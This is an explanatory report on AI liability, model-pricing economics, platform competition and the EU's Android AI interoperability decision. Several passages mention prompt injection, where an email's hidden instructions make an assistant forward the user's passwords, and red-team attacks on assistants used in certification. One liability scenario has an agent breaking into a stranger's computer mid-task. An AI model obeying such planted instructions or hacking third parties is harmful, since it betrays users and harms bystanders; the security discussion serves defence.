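Several proposals would add liability for AI companies, but Congress has passed none of them. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November 2026 and published as a discussion draft in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

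"Developer" here seems to mean the company that builds a frontier model, such as OpenAI, not someone who writes a note-taking app. The rule fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during an ordinary task, but it fits the earlier examples less well. The fraudster intended the letters, so they weren't an unintended action by the model. A patient who relies on a bad summary is a user of the app and might not count as a third party. This kind of liability depends on who built the model, so it would probably matter little whose key paid for the request.

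*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposed legislation as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. Those penalties would go to the government, so they wouldn't compensate anyone who was hurt.

Other proposals divide responsibility differently. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If an agent runs on a user's key, liability under that bill would depend heavily on whether the "operator"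 is the user who started it or the company whose app runs it. A draft by Senate negotiators would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

AI companies can't count on the administration to exempt them from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

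### A health app gives harmful advice

Suppose an Irish company releases a health app in 2027. A patient in France takes warfarin, which thins the blood, and asks the app whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The app answers yes. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up in hospital.

The company is the provider of the system under the AI Act, whichever model the app uses, and the patient has no duties because the use is personal. An app that gives this kind of advice is probably a medical device. EU rules generally require an outside body to assess such software before it goes on sale. If the company skipped that step, a French court would presume the app was defective, because it broke a safety rule meant to prevent this sort of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices wouldn't yet apply in 2027.

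#### With the developer's key

The patient's simplest claim is against the company. The company probably has a copy of the question and the answer on its server, and the court can order it to disclose them.

The patient could also sue OpenAI as the maker of a defective component, but that would be harder. OpenAI supplies a general-purpose model, and its policies forbid customers to use it for tailored medical advice without a suitable professional involved. People are entitled to expect less from such a model than from a health app. OpenAI could also blame the app's design, for instance if the app company never gave the model a reliable list of drug interactions. The claim would be worth pursuing mainly if the app company couldn't pay.

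#### With the user's key

The company still designed the app and sold it as a source of health advice, even if it argues that the patient chose the model, signed the contract with OpenAI and paid for the answer. If the app's menu listed OpenAI, the company agreed to the connection, so under the Directive it remains liable for that component as well.

However, the patient's own choices could reduce the compensation. If the app recommended one tested model and warned that others gave unreliable advice about medicines, a court could find the patient partly at fault for choosing a cheaper model anyway. That would be less likely if the app listed twelve models and showed only their prices.

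The main difference is who holds the evidence. If the request went straight from the phone to OpenAI, the company has no copy. OpenAI may have one under the patient's account, but only for as long as it keeps such records. The patient should therefore save the answer from the app's history before deleting anything.

#### With the phone's built-in model

Apple now replaces OpenAI as the maker of the component, and the company that makes the app is still liable for it. Apple would argue, as OpenAI would, that a general model for light tasks shouldn't decide which medicines people can combine. Apple's guardrails let the answer through, but they mostly screen for sensitive content, and a calmly worded but wrong answer about ibuprofen contains none.

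Apple has no log of the exchange, so the patient's lawyer may have to reproduce it. An expert could ask the app the same question a hundred times on a phone with the same software. If the app approved the ibuprofen eight times, that would be good evidence of a defect, even though most of the answers were correct. The expert would need to act quickly, because a system update may replace the model.

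An update might also have caused the mistake. If the app warned against ibuprofen in every test before the update and stopped afterwards, the patient has a stronger case against Apple. The app's maker would have a reasonable claim against Apple for a share of the compensation, unless its contract with Apple rules that out. It would still have to explain to the patient why it hadn't retested a health app after the model changed.

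#### If the patient lived in the United States

The same patient in Florida would sue under state law. They could cite Garcia's case to argue that the app is a product, but the company could reply that the harm came from words, and the judge in that case allowed product claims about an app's design but not about its words. A claim that the app lacked a basic check for drug interactions is about design, so it has a better chance than a claim that one sentence was false. The FTC could separately act against the company if it had advertised the app as safe for such questions without testing it.

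## What do platform runtimes and user-held keys do to competition?

A developer choosing between these arrangements will probably look at the bill before thinking about liability. Suppose the note-taking app has 10,000 daily users who each send 20 requests a day, and each request takes 2,000 tokens, counting both the notes and the answer. The app then uses

10,000 × 20 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens a day.

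At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, that costs $200 a day, or $6,000 in a 30-day month. Each request costs a tenth of a cent, ten times as much as in the earlier examples, because people are now sending longer texts.

### Who pays the $6,000?

If the app uses the developer's key, the developer pays the whole model bill. A developer who charges $5 a month for a paid version needs 1,200 subscribers, or 12 percent of the daily users, to cover that bill, and more after the app store's commission.

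If users bring their own keys, the developer pays nothing and the average user pays 60 cents a month. The total is still $6,000, but heavy users now pay for their own requests. Someone who sends 200 requests a day pays $6 a month, most of which other subscribers would have covered under the developer's key.

If the phone's own model does the work, nobody is billed for it. Based on the older iPhone measurements mentioned earlier, writing twenty 100-token answers would use about 2 percent of the battery, and reading the notes would use some more. The platform owner has already paid to train the model and has to recover that money elsewhere, for example by selling phones.

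These sums will soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

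Prices fall fastest for new abilities. When a model first reaches a score, the price of achieving that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Language models have been able to summarise a page of notes for years, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for this app.

| | Developer's key | Users' own keys | Model on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
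| Developer's monthly bill now | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average user's monthly bill now | Whatever the app charges | $0.60, plus whatever the app charges | Whatever the app charges |
| Model bill in a year, if prices fall 13-fold | $460 for the developer | 5 cents per user | $0 |
| Model bill in a year, if prices fall 4.7-fold | $1,280 for the developer | 13 cents per user | $0 |

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found token prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A reader, Nils H. Lehr, noted in a comment on their article that AI companies have been making losses. Investors may therefore be paying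 for part of the fall, and a developer can't count on that continuing.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill either. If the developer replaced the "Summarise" button with an agent that used 13 times as many tokens, a 13-fold price cut would leave the bill at $6,000. Raycast had a similar problem. Its *Changes to Bring Your Own AI in v2* explains that the company used to include all use of AI models in one flat subscription, but growing token use, partly from agents, made this look unsustainable.

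For a simple feature, though, falling model prices make the platform owner's free model less attractive. A developer who owes $460 a month can cover it with 92 subscribers at $5 each, and may prefer to pay for a model that doesn't change with every system update. The free model will remain most valuable to developers whose apps earn nothing.

### Who gains from a free model, and who loses?

A free built-in model could let a student release the note-taking app without investors or a credit card. A large competitor could always afford $6,000 a month, so the free model removes one of its advantages. But the competitor gets the same model on the same terms, and Apple can build the same feature into its own apps. When every note-taking app has a "Summarise" button, the student has to attract users with something else.

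A company that sells access to a small model can't compete on price if it charges $0.50 per million tokens for roughly what the phone does for free. It has to offer something the built-in model lacks, such as support for older phones or a promise to keep the same version available for two years.

A company that sells only a small model also has other cheap competitors. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Anyone with such a card can therefore get last year's best performance without paying a provider. The large providers are cutting prices too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues from Epoch AI's figures that open models threaten these providers less than people think, because the providers' own models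 keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is reassuring for OpenAI, but it means even more competition for a company with only a small model to sell.

When a model runs on the device, the user supplies the chip and the electricity, so each request costs the platform owner close to nothing. It would therefore be hard to call a price of zero unfair on the grounds that it is below cost, although training the model was expensive. Apple also has an ordinary commercial reason to offer on-device AI for free. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, notes that Apple has long favoured powerful hardware it can sell at a high price, and AI that runs on the phone needs powerful hardware.

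Private Cloud Compute differs because Apple pays for the servers. At the prices assumed here, an app with 200,000 equally active daily users would use $120,000 of tokens a month. If the app outgrew Apple's limit for free access, its developer would have to pay that bill, move the feature to the weaker on-device model, or remove it. A developer who expects an app to grow should estimate the bill before building on the free service.

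### Do users' own keys make it easier to switch?

In June, GitHub (2026) added support for users' own keys to its Copilot app, which runs programming agents. A user can connect OpenAI, Anthropic and several other services, or a model on their own computer, and choose a model for each session from one menu. If Anthropic raised its prices, the user could switch to an OpenAI model for the next session and keep the same app.

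Users' keys can also help new providers, the kind of company that a free built-in model hurts. The Copilot app accepts the address of any service that uses OpenAI's request format, so a small company can reach Copilot users without first making a deal with GitHub.

Switching can be fiddly even for programmers. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, blocked its own models whenever a user had an OpenAI key turned on, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. Users had to turn the key off to use those models and on again afterwards. In *Model override gets deactivated*, staff confirmed that the key setting could turn off without notice and suggested checking it before long tasks. In *With custom model api key get request error*, staff explained that GPT-5 models at one stage didn't work with users' keys at all, because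 Cursor sent those requests in an older format that the models didn't accept.

Those threads are complaints, so they don't show how often such problems occur. But a person who only wants a summary of their medical notes is less likely than a programmer to open an account with a provider or find the right setting. For most people the effort of setting up a key probably outweighs a saving of a few cents.

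Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use their own keys. Raycast says that many of its users' keys come from their employers, and that its option for connecting other services is used mostly at large companies. If that is typical, employers rather than users often choose the provider and can switch to another.

Users may not save money either. Version 2 of Raycast no longer accepts users' keys without the paid Pro plan, and the company has no immediate plans for a cheaper plan without its built-in models. Raycast's argument is that a key pays for the model, while the subscription pays for the rest of the product. That is reasonable, since somebody has to pay the people who build the app. But it also means that a key moves the cost of the model to the user without necessarily making the app cheaper. (The same page says that requests on users' keys go directly to the provider,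 whereas Raycast's manual page on keys has them pass through its servers.)

Raycast also describes connecting a ChatGPT or Claude subscription to its AI features. This is easier for users than setting up a key, but a new app has less freedom because it needs the provider's permission.

### Could one assistant win because people carry one phone?

Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, worries more about assistants than about individual apps. An assistant can act across the whole phone, for instance by finding a message, booking a table and putting the time in a calendar. She wrote her paper in July 2026 to support a draft EU order on Android, shortly before the European Commission made its final decision.

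She starts from the fact that most people carry one phone. Any assistant they use has to work on that phone, so the operating system must let the user call it up, let it see what the user is doing, let it act in other apps, and give it some of the phone's computing power. Google and Apple control all four on their own systems, and both offer their own assistants.

Scott Morton writes that on Android, holding down the home button opened only Google's tools, and only one assistant at a time could search the data that apps store centrally on the phone. A rival without these functions would be a worse assistant even with a better model, so people would choose Google's. Google could then learn from more conversations than its rivals and improve its assistant. Eventually the market would "tip", meaning that Google's lead would become too large for anyone to overcome.

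Scott Morton would rather act early, even though several strong companies already compete. She names Gemini, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and accepts that competition is arguably more robust than it was in search when Google first signed exclusive contracts. But she argues that AI changes so fast that the market could tip before anyone has time to stop it, and an antitrust case can take a decade.

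Speed could also work against Google, because a rival with a much better model can attract users quickly. People can still use several assistants on one phone. ChatGPT became popular as a website and an ordinary app, without control of any phone. Scott Morton says a rival limited to an ordinary app is unlikely to succeed because it can't do the most useful things people expect. This is plausible for booking a table, but ChatGPT's success is good evidence against it for answering questions.

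The step about learning from users is also uncertain. Scott Morton says only that Google "may" learn from their interactions. Google can't learn much from requests to the model in AICore, because it keeps no record of them, but it might learn from conversations with Gemini in the cloud. She also describes AICore as reserved for Google's own services, but other apps can use it within limits, so the disadvantage is smaller than she suggests.

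Her argument is therefore strongest for assistants that read messages and act in other apps, because a rival without that access can't make up for it with a better model. If people came to rely on one such assistant, users of the note-taking app might ask it for a summary instead of pressing the app's button. The app's developer would then need the assistant's owner to treat the app fairly.

### How much is a default worth?

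The best evidence comes from web search. In August 2024 a US federal court found, after a full trial, that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, partly by paying Apple about 36 percent of search revenue to be the default search engine in Safari, Siri and Spotlight, the iPhone's search feature. Scott Morton puts those payments at more than $20 billion a year. Google also required makers of certified Android phones to install its search app and place it on the home screen.

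iPhone users could change the search engine in the settings. Google still paid billions to be the one they didn't have to choose, which suggests that it expected many of them never to change it. The court found that these agreements kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve.

The case is strong evidence that defaults matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter. The payments show what the default was worth to Google, but not how many people would have chosen Google anyway. Google may also have paid part of the money just to keep a rival from becoming the default.

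Defaults could matter even more for assistants than for search engines. A search engine that wasn't the default still worked properly once someone opened it, but an assistant without access to the user's messages can't do the same job as one that has it. On the other hand, millions of people have chosen to install a chatbot, and some pay for it every month. They may be more willing to change a setting than people who used the default search engine.

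Offering users a choice may not be enough if it is poorly designed. Scott Morton calls Google's choice screens for search in the EU "unhelpful" and says platforms have discouraged users with repeated permission requests and warnings. Apple could provide better evidence by releasing Extensions, its feature for choosing another company's model, and publishing how many people change the default.

Unlike users, developers can test several models before release, and changing the model in Apple's framework takes one line of code, so the default itself probably has little effect on their choice. The alternative's cost of $6,000 a month gives them a stronger reason to stay with Apple's model.

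### Why does Apple's agreement with Google matter?

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. According to press reports cited by Scott Morton, Apple gets a custom trillion-parameter version of Gemini, which it can use for distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers). Google also becomes Apple's "preferred cloud provider" for AI. Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion a year, and up to $5 billion in total.

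Apple appears to pay Google for the model, while Google pays Apple for search. Scott Morton points out that it is hard to interpret one payment without the other. If Google pays Apple $20 billion a year for search, a 5 percent increase would cancel out the entire $1 billion payment for the model. Outsiders can't tell whether Apple is buying a model or Google is, in effect, paying for a place on the iPhone.

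She fears the second, because Google already controls Android. If the agreement kept rivals off iPhones as well, they would lose both main ways to reach people on their phones. She therefore wants the European Commission to investigate it separately.

Some of what is known about the agreement is less alarming. ChatGPT is still available in Siri, and app developers can use Claude through Apple's framework. Apple can also bargain hard because it is such a large customer and could replace Gemini with another company's technology. Most users would not notice the change, since Apple sells the models under its own name.

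The tipping argument also depends on Google getting conversations to learn from. If Apple keeps its promise not to store requests to Private Cloud Compute, the agreement gives Google money but no conversations. Google's rivals could still be worse off, because the requests people make to Siri don't go to them.

Whether the agreement harms competition depends mostly on terms the companies haven't made public, especially whether Apple may base its models on anyone else's, how long the agreement lasts, and whether Google's search payments depend on it. Scott Morton accepts that an outsider can't assess the contract as a competition authority could, and this limit is a good reason to investigate but not yet evidence of harm.

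The agreement also makes the two free models available to app developers less independent than they look. The on-device model on an Android phone is Gemini Nano, and the one on an iPhone is now partly based on Gemini too. Apple trains and filters its own versions, so they will behave differently in many ways, but a weakness that a developer finds in one model may also be present in the other.

### Why did OpenAI decide to leave Cursor?

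Companies other than platform owners can also close off a route to users. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a code editor through which many programmers used OpenAI's models. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, so a competitor of OpenAI now controlled the editor. Cursor had offered Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI business, since July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

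Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It gave two examples involving Elon Musk's companies: after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling OpenAI's models.

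The contract determined the timing, because it let OpenAI cancel only for a limited period after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI also wanted more assurance about how customers would use Astra, its next model, because of its capabilities. It therefore planned to keep supplying Cursor with existing models until the deadline but to withhold new ones.

IDC, a market research firm, takes the risk of distillation seriously in its analysis *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor could collect a large number of OpenAI's answers to difficult programming tasks, which would be valuable training data for Grok. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. It also thinks the withdrawal would have helped OpenAI's Codex by removing a leading alternative.

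OpenAI's stated reason and its commercial interest both favored the decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more. Anthropic had faced a similar choice when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another code editor, and had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. Yet hours after OpenAI's announcement about Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. IDC suspects that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computers influenced its decision. An app's access to a model can evidently depend on who owns the app and what else the companies buy from each other.

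#### Would users' own keys have kept working?

With their own keys, users could continue using OpenAI's models in only part of Cursor. OpenAI's help page said they could enter a key to use the models in Cursor's local Chat and Agent features, at standard API prices. They could also connect through a gateway or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, or install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor and sign in with a ChatGPT subscription.

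A user's own key did not work in Cursor's Tab, which completes code as the user types, or in Auto, which chooses a model for each request. It also didn't cover cloud agents, automated tasks or the command-line tool. A programmer who mostly asked questions in the chat window would have lost little except the convenience of a single bill, but a company that ran cloud agents would have had to use another model or product.

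Users' keys also wouldn't have fully solved the problem OpenAI described. IDC argues that the keys would give OpenAI a direct contract with each customer, which could make misuse easier to trace and punish. That helps if the customer breaks the rules. But the editor still has to display the answers, so its owner could try to collect them for training, no matter whose key paid for the request. OpenAI would then depend on technical checks or on a promise from the editor's owner, such as the one in the contract OpenAI wanted to end.

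In the end, nobody had to rely on these alternatives. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access never stopped. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. Reuters also reported that the agreement would give more developers and businesses access to Astra.

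OpenAI says the new agreement has stronger protections for how others use its models and their answers. This is consistent with its original explanation, a concern about broken terms, but equally consistent with OpenAI having given notice partly to get a better deal.

A user's own OpenAI key was a useful backup because it didn't depend on OpenAI's contract with Cursor, but it worked only as long as both companies allowed it. OpenAI warned that Cursor might change these features, and SpaceX could have removed the box for OpenAI keys in any update. To guard against that too, a programmer needed a second editor that accepted the same key.

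## How is the EU opening Android's AI functions, and who polices them afterwards?

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to let other companies' AI services use Android's functions as its own services do, whereas no law obliges SpaceX to accept OpenAI keys in its code editor. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must do for 11 of these functions. A rival assistant will be able to start when the user says its name, act in other apps and run its own model on the phone.

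Some of these functions would also let a malicious assistant read a person's messages or order goods in their name. Google may therefore restrict five of them to certified services. It will write the certification terms, although it competes with the companies that will apply.

### What Article 6(7) requires

The duty comes from Article 6(7) of the DMA. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a legal commentary on the Commission's April draft, explains that the article binds every gatekeeper designated for an operating system: Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. They must give competitors free access to hardware and software features, equivalent to what their own services have. A gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. Much of the dispute over Android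 is about how far this exception goes.

Article 6(7) doesn't mention wake words or language models, so the European Commission used a procedure for specifying what an individual company must do. According to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission opened the case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and had six months from the opening to reach a decision.

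The result is binding, but it doesn't find that Google broke the law and it carries no fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google fails to comply, the Commission can bring a separate case. The Express Tribune (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Google would be tens of billions of euros. Houthoff's *Google fined* (2026) reports that the Commission already fined Google twice under the DMA in other cases in July, for a total of €890 million.

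The Commission wanted to act early for much the same reason as Scott Morton, who fears that Google's lead could become too large to overcome. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and the Commission says many of the functions an assistant needs are available almost exclusively to Gemini.

### Eleven functions, or twelve?

The Commission sorts the functions into four groups.

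| Group | Functions that rivals can use | Functions that may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake words | None |
| Knowing the context | Data that apps store on the phone; information and display space for timely suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Stored app data; timely suggestions |
| Acting for the user | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; operating an app through its screen; changing system settings | All three |
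| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; work in the background | None |

That makes 11 functions, but Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the final decision, counts 12 by removing only "proactive suggestions" from the 13 in the April draft. The difference probably comes from access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, which the draft and the commentary both treat as a separate function. The Commission now lists this access under tasks that apps offer to assistants, so Google has the same obligations on either count.

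The dropped function would have let other apps contribute to Google's suggestions. Rivals can still offer their own suggestions. For example, if a friend asks when a user's flight lands, a rival assistant could find the flight number in an email and offer it unprompted.

Users have to consent before an assistant gets this access, and app developers can choose which tasks to open to assistants. The developer of the note-taking app could let assistants create a note but not read old ones. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical blog post about the decision, adds that developers apparently can't open a task to Gemini alone and have to open it to all assistants if they open it to one.

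### Google's models and rival models on the phone

A company can buy more chips and memory for a model it runs in the cloud, but a model on a phone can use only what the operating system allows. The Commission gives AI services three rights here.

Rivals can use Google's on-device models, including Gemini Nano, on equal terms with Google's own services. If Gemini gets a summary in one second, a rival requesting the same summary from the same model shouldn't have to wait three. But Google could probably keep its limits on how often an app can call Gemini Nano, as long as its own services face the same limits, so the note-taking app might get "busy" errors as often as it does now.

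AI companies can also install their own models and share them with other apps. If a company offered a small model that summarised medical notes in Polish better than Gemini Nano, a single copy on the phone could serve the note-taking app and any other app that used it. But the note-taking app's developer couldn't count on users having the model, and the company could change it or start charging for it.

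Other apps could already send requests to Google's models through AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano, but they lacked AICore's privileged ability to install and run models of their own. This difference explains why Scott Morton's paper for Bruegel (2026) calls AICore reserved for Google's services, while the European Commission says the models in its decision were "already made accessible to third parties". The April draft would have opened the system interfaces that AICore uses, or equivalents, which suggests that Google had kept those interfaces for itself.

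The third right lets an assistant work in the background on the same terms as Google's apps, so it could finish a task while the screen is off. The Commission requires only that Google's rules be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. Google could still limit background work to save the battery, as long as the limits also applied to Gemini. Daring Fireball overstates the right when it describes it as permission to run at any time and for any length of time.

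Google has to provide all of this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't pass the work on to those manufacturers, and they don't have to add any hardware. The decision doesn't help rivals with their cloud costs, so a company whose assistant sends hard questions to a server still has to pay for that server, while Google can use its own.

#### How could anyone check that access is equal?

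Equal access is hard to measure when several models compete for one chip. *All for One, and One for None* cites research showing that low-priority tasks slow down more than others when a chip is busy. A rival's model could be slow because Google treats it unfairly or because it is less efficient. The Android draft was less specific than the Commission's earlier decision about Apple, which set numerical targets for the speed of one Wi-Fi feature.

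The final measures also give Google more choice about how it complies. They now promise rival models the same functionality instead of the same interfaces, except for anything "available only to internal operating system components". *Keeping the Gate* points out that outsiders can test a documented interface directly, but have to run experiments to find out whether two routes work equally well. The exception is also a problem because Google, which designs the system, decides which components are internal.

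One advantage of looser wording is that Google can improve its code without asking the Commission to amend the decision. Rivals can also run useful tests, such as sending the same request to Gemini Nano through Gemini and through their own assistant on the same phone, and comparing the response times.

#### Who stops misuse of the models?

The final scheme requires certification for other functions, but not for access to the on-device models. Apple (2026) had objected to the April draft because Google would have no way to shut out a company it knew was misusing its models, and the final scheme doesn't resolve that problem. Google could still invoke the general exception for integrity, and AICore's safety checks still apply to requests to Gemini Nano. But Google keeps no record of those requests, so it would depend on others to report misuse.

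If the fraudster from the earlier examples used a shared model from one of Google's rivals, the guardrails would presumably be the rival's. The Commission's public explanation doesn't specify who has to check them.

### When does Google have to comply?

The Commission's page gives these deadlines.

| Date | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification, for comment |
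| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the functions in Android 18, except for simultaneous wake words |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 |

The draft would have required most of the changes by 1 January 2027, so the final decision gives Google seven more months. Gemini will keep its advantages in the meantime.

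Simultaneous wake words take longest partly because they are technically difficult. A phone listens for "Hey Google" with a low-power chip that has little memory, and each additional assistant uses some of that memory. The draft let Google limit the number of assistants to what the chip could handle, but it set no minimum. An older phone may therefore still be unable to listen for both ChatGPT and Claude.

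### How will certification work?

Google may ask an assistant to meet standards of privacy, security and integrity before it uses any of the five sensitive functions. Google can't add commercial conditions, such as a fee or a promise to use its advertising. The Commission says that independent third parties will certify services alongside Google, and that each assessment must finish within four weeks. A company that applies on 1 May 2027 should have an answer by the end of the month, two months before the functions have to open.

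Wolters Kluwer reports that the 32 pages of measures require an assistant to be able to interpret what a user wants and act on it. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords. The developer needs procedures for keeping up with new weaknesses. Services that aren't AI assistants can apply for the same functions through a separate process.

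Google's role continues after it certifies an assistant. It approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. The suspension applies to the five restricted functions, so the assistant could still answer questions as an ordinary app.

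Suspension is poorly suited to stopping one bad user. If a fraudster used a certified assistant to send letters to pensioners through an email app, Google could suspend the assistant for everyone, but only the assistant's provider could close the fraudster's account. Suspension works better when the assistant itself is dangerous, for instance because attackers have found a way to take it over. Google can then act within hours, whereas the Commission might need months.

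### Does certification give Google its discretion back?

*Keeping the Gate* argues that it does. The five restricted functions include most of what makes an assistant more useful than a chatbot, so a rival can't match Gemini until it passes a test that Google helps to run. The paper adds that regulators will find it hard to check conditions such as "adequately hardened". It also notes that Google's automated systems for disabling harmful apps have a history of blocking harmless ones, and that the measures don't make clear how strong the evidence for a suspension must be.

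The commentary bases its legal objection on the Commission's March 2025 decision, addressed to Apple, about connecting watches, headphones and other devices to iPhones. The Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also said that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, but had accepted only integrity. Yet the Commission now lets Google set standards for "privacy, security and integrity".

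The commentary suggests that the Commission sees AI assistants as riskier than connected devices. This distinction is reasonable, since a hijacked assistant can send an email and a faulty pair of headphones can't. The difference in risk explains why the Commission might want a different rule, but not how the same article can support both rules. If the reasoning in the Apple decision was right, the security conditions for Android need a better legal basis than the danger assistants pose.

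The conditions could still be fair if Google has to apply them to itself. In the Apple decision, the Commission required integrity measures to apply equally to the gatekeeper's own services and to be open to independent verification, and the April draft for Android kept that wording. "Adequately hardened" is vague but testable. The researchers who attacked Apple's on-device model counted how many attempts succeeded. A certifier could run the same hidden-instruction attacks against Gemini and an applicant, publish both results, and refuse the applicant only if it did clearly worse than Gemini.

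Google could also write terms that look neutral but still keep rivals away. Its record on another part of the DMA gives some reason for concern. PPC Land's *google loses fight to strip 90 of unique queries* describes the Commission's findings about Google's programme for offering search data to competitors. Google's privacy filter removed at least 90 percent of unique queries, and only one company took a licence. The Commission could catch similar problems when it reviews the draft certification terms in February 2027, before anyone applies.

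Outsiders will see less of Google's progress than they would have under the draft measures. Under the draft, Google would have had to supply public versions of all its compliance reports. Under the final measures, it must do so automatically only for the final report on each function, and for other reports only if the Commission asks. Rival companies are the most likely to notice a missing function or an unfair delay, so the Commission will depend more on its own staff to find these problems.

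In April, the think tank network EPICENTER proposed an alternative that would have given Google less control. Its paper *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) recommended opening ordinary functions to every app but limiting deep access to services certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Deep access would then have depended on a standard that the gatekeeper doesn't write. But a general product standard may not test for the particular ways attackers hijack AI assistants.

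### Is the access too dangerous?

On the day the Commission announced the decision, Google's lawyer Kent Walker told Reuters that it risked undermining "vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans".

Apple had made the argument in more detail in May, writing that the draft relied too heavily on users' consent, because people can't keep track of permissions that several apps use continuously and in combination. Encryption doesn't help either, since an assistant allowed to read a message sees it after the phone has decrypted it. The risks can be real even though both companies have a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

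The final decision lets Google require an assessment for outside assistants that use the five restricted functions. If Google does require it, an unknown developer can't release an assistant that operates other apps through their screens without passing. Daring Fireball wrote that Google can't check outside assistants at all, which is wrong for these five functions.

The objection still has force for live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which isn't on the restricted list. Oddly, an assistant may need certification to change the screen's brightness but not to watch the screen, where it can see a bank balance or medical notes if it has permission. Rivals need the same consent as Google does and are subject to data protection law, but a dishonest company might ignore the law until it was caught.

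### Will Google stop inventing things?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects mainly on economic grounds. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) argues that rivals will benefit from Google's investment without paying for it. Google has to share each new capability of the listed functions, free of charge, as soon as its own services get it. If Google spends two years developing Android's ability to operate other apps, OpenAI gets the result on the same day as Gemini.

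This could well make some projects less attractive to Google, but the effect is probably uneven. Google loses little income from equal access to Gemini Nano, which it had already opened to other developers for free. It loses more on functions it built to set Gemini apart, though it keeps that advantage outside the EU and can still compete inside it with a better model. Rivals also have more reason to invest, because a better assistant will be able to do more on the phone. Neither side has figures to show which effect is larger.

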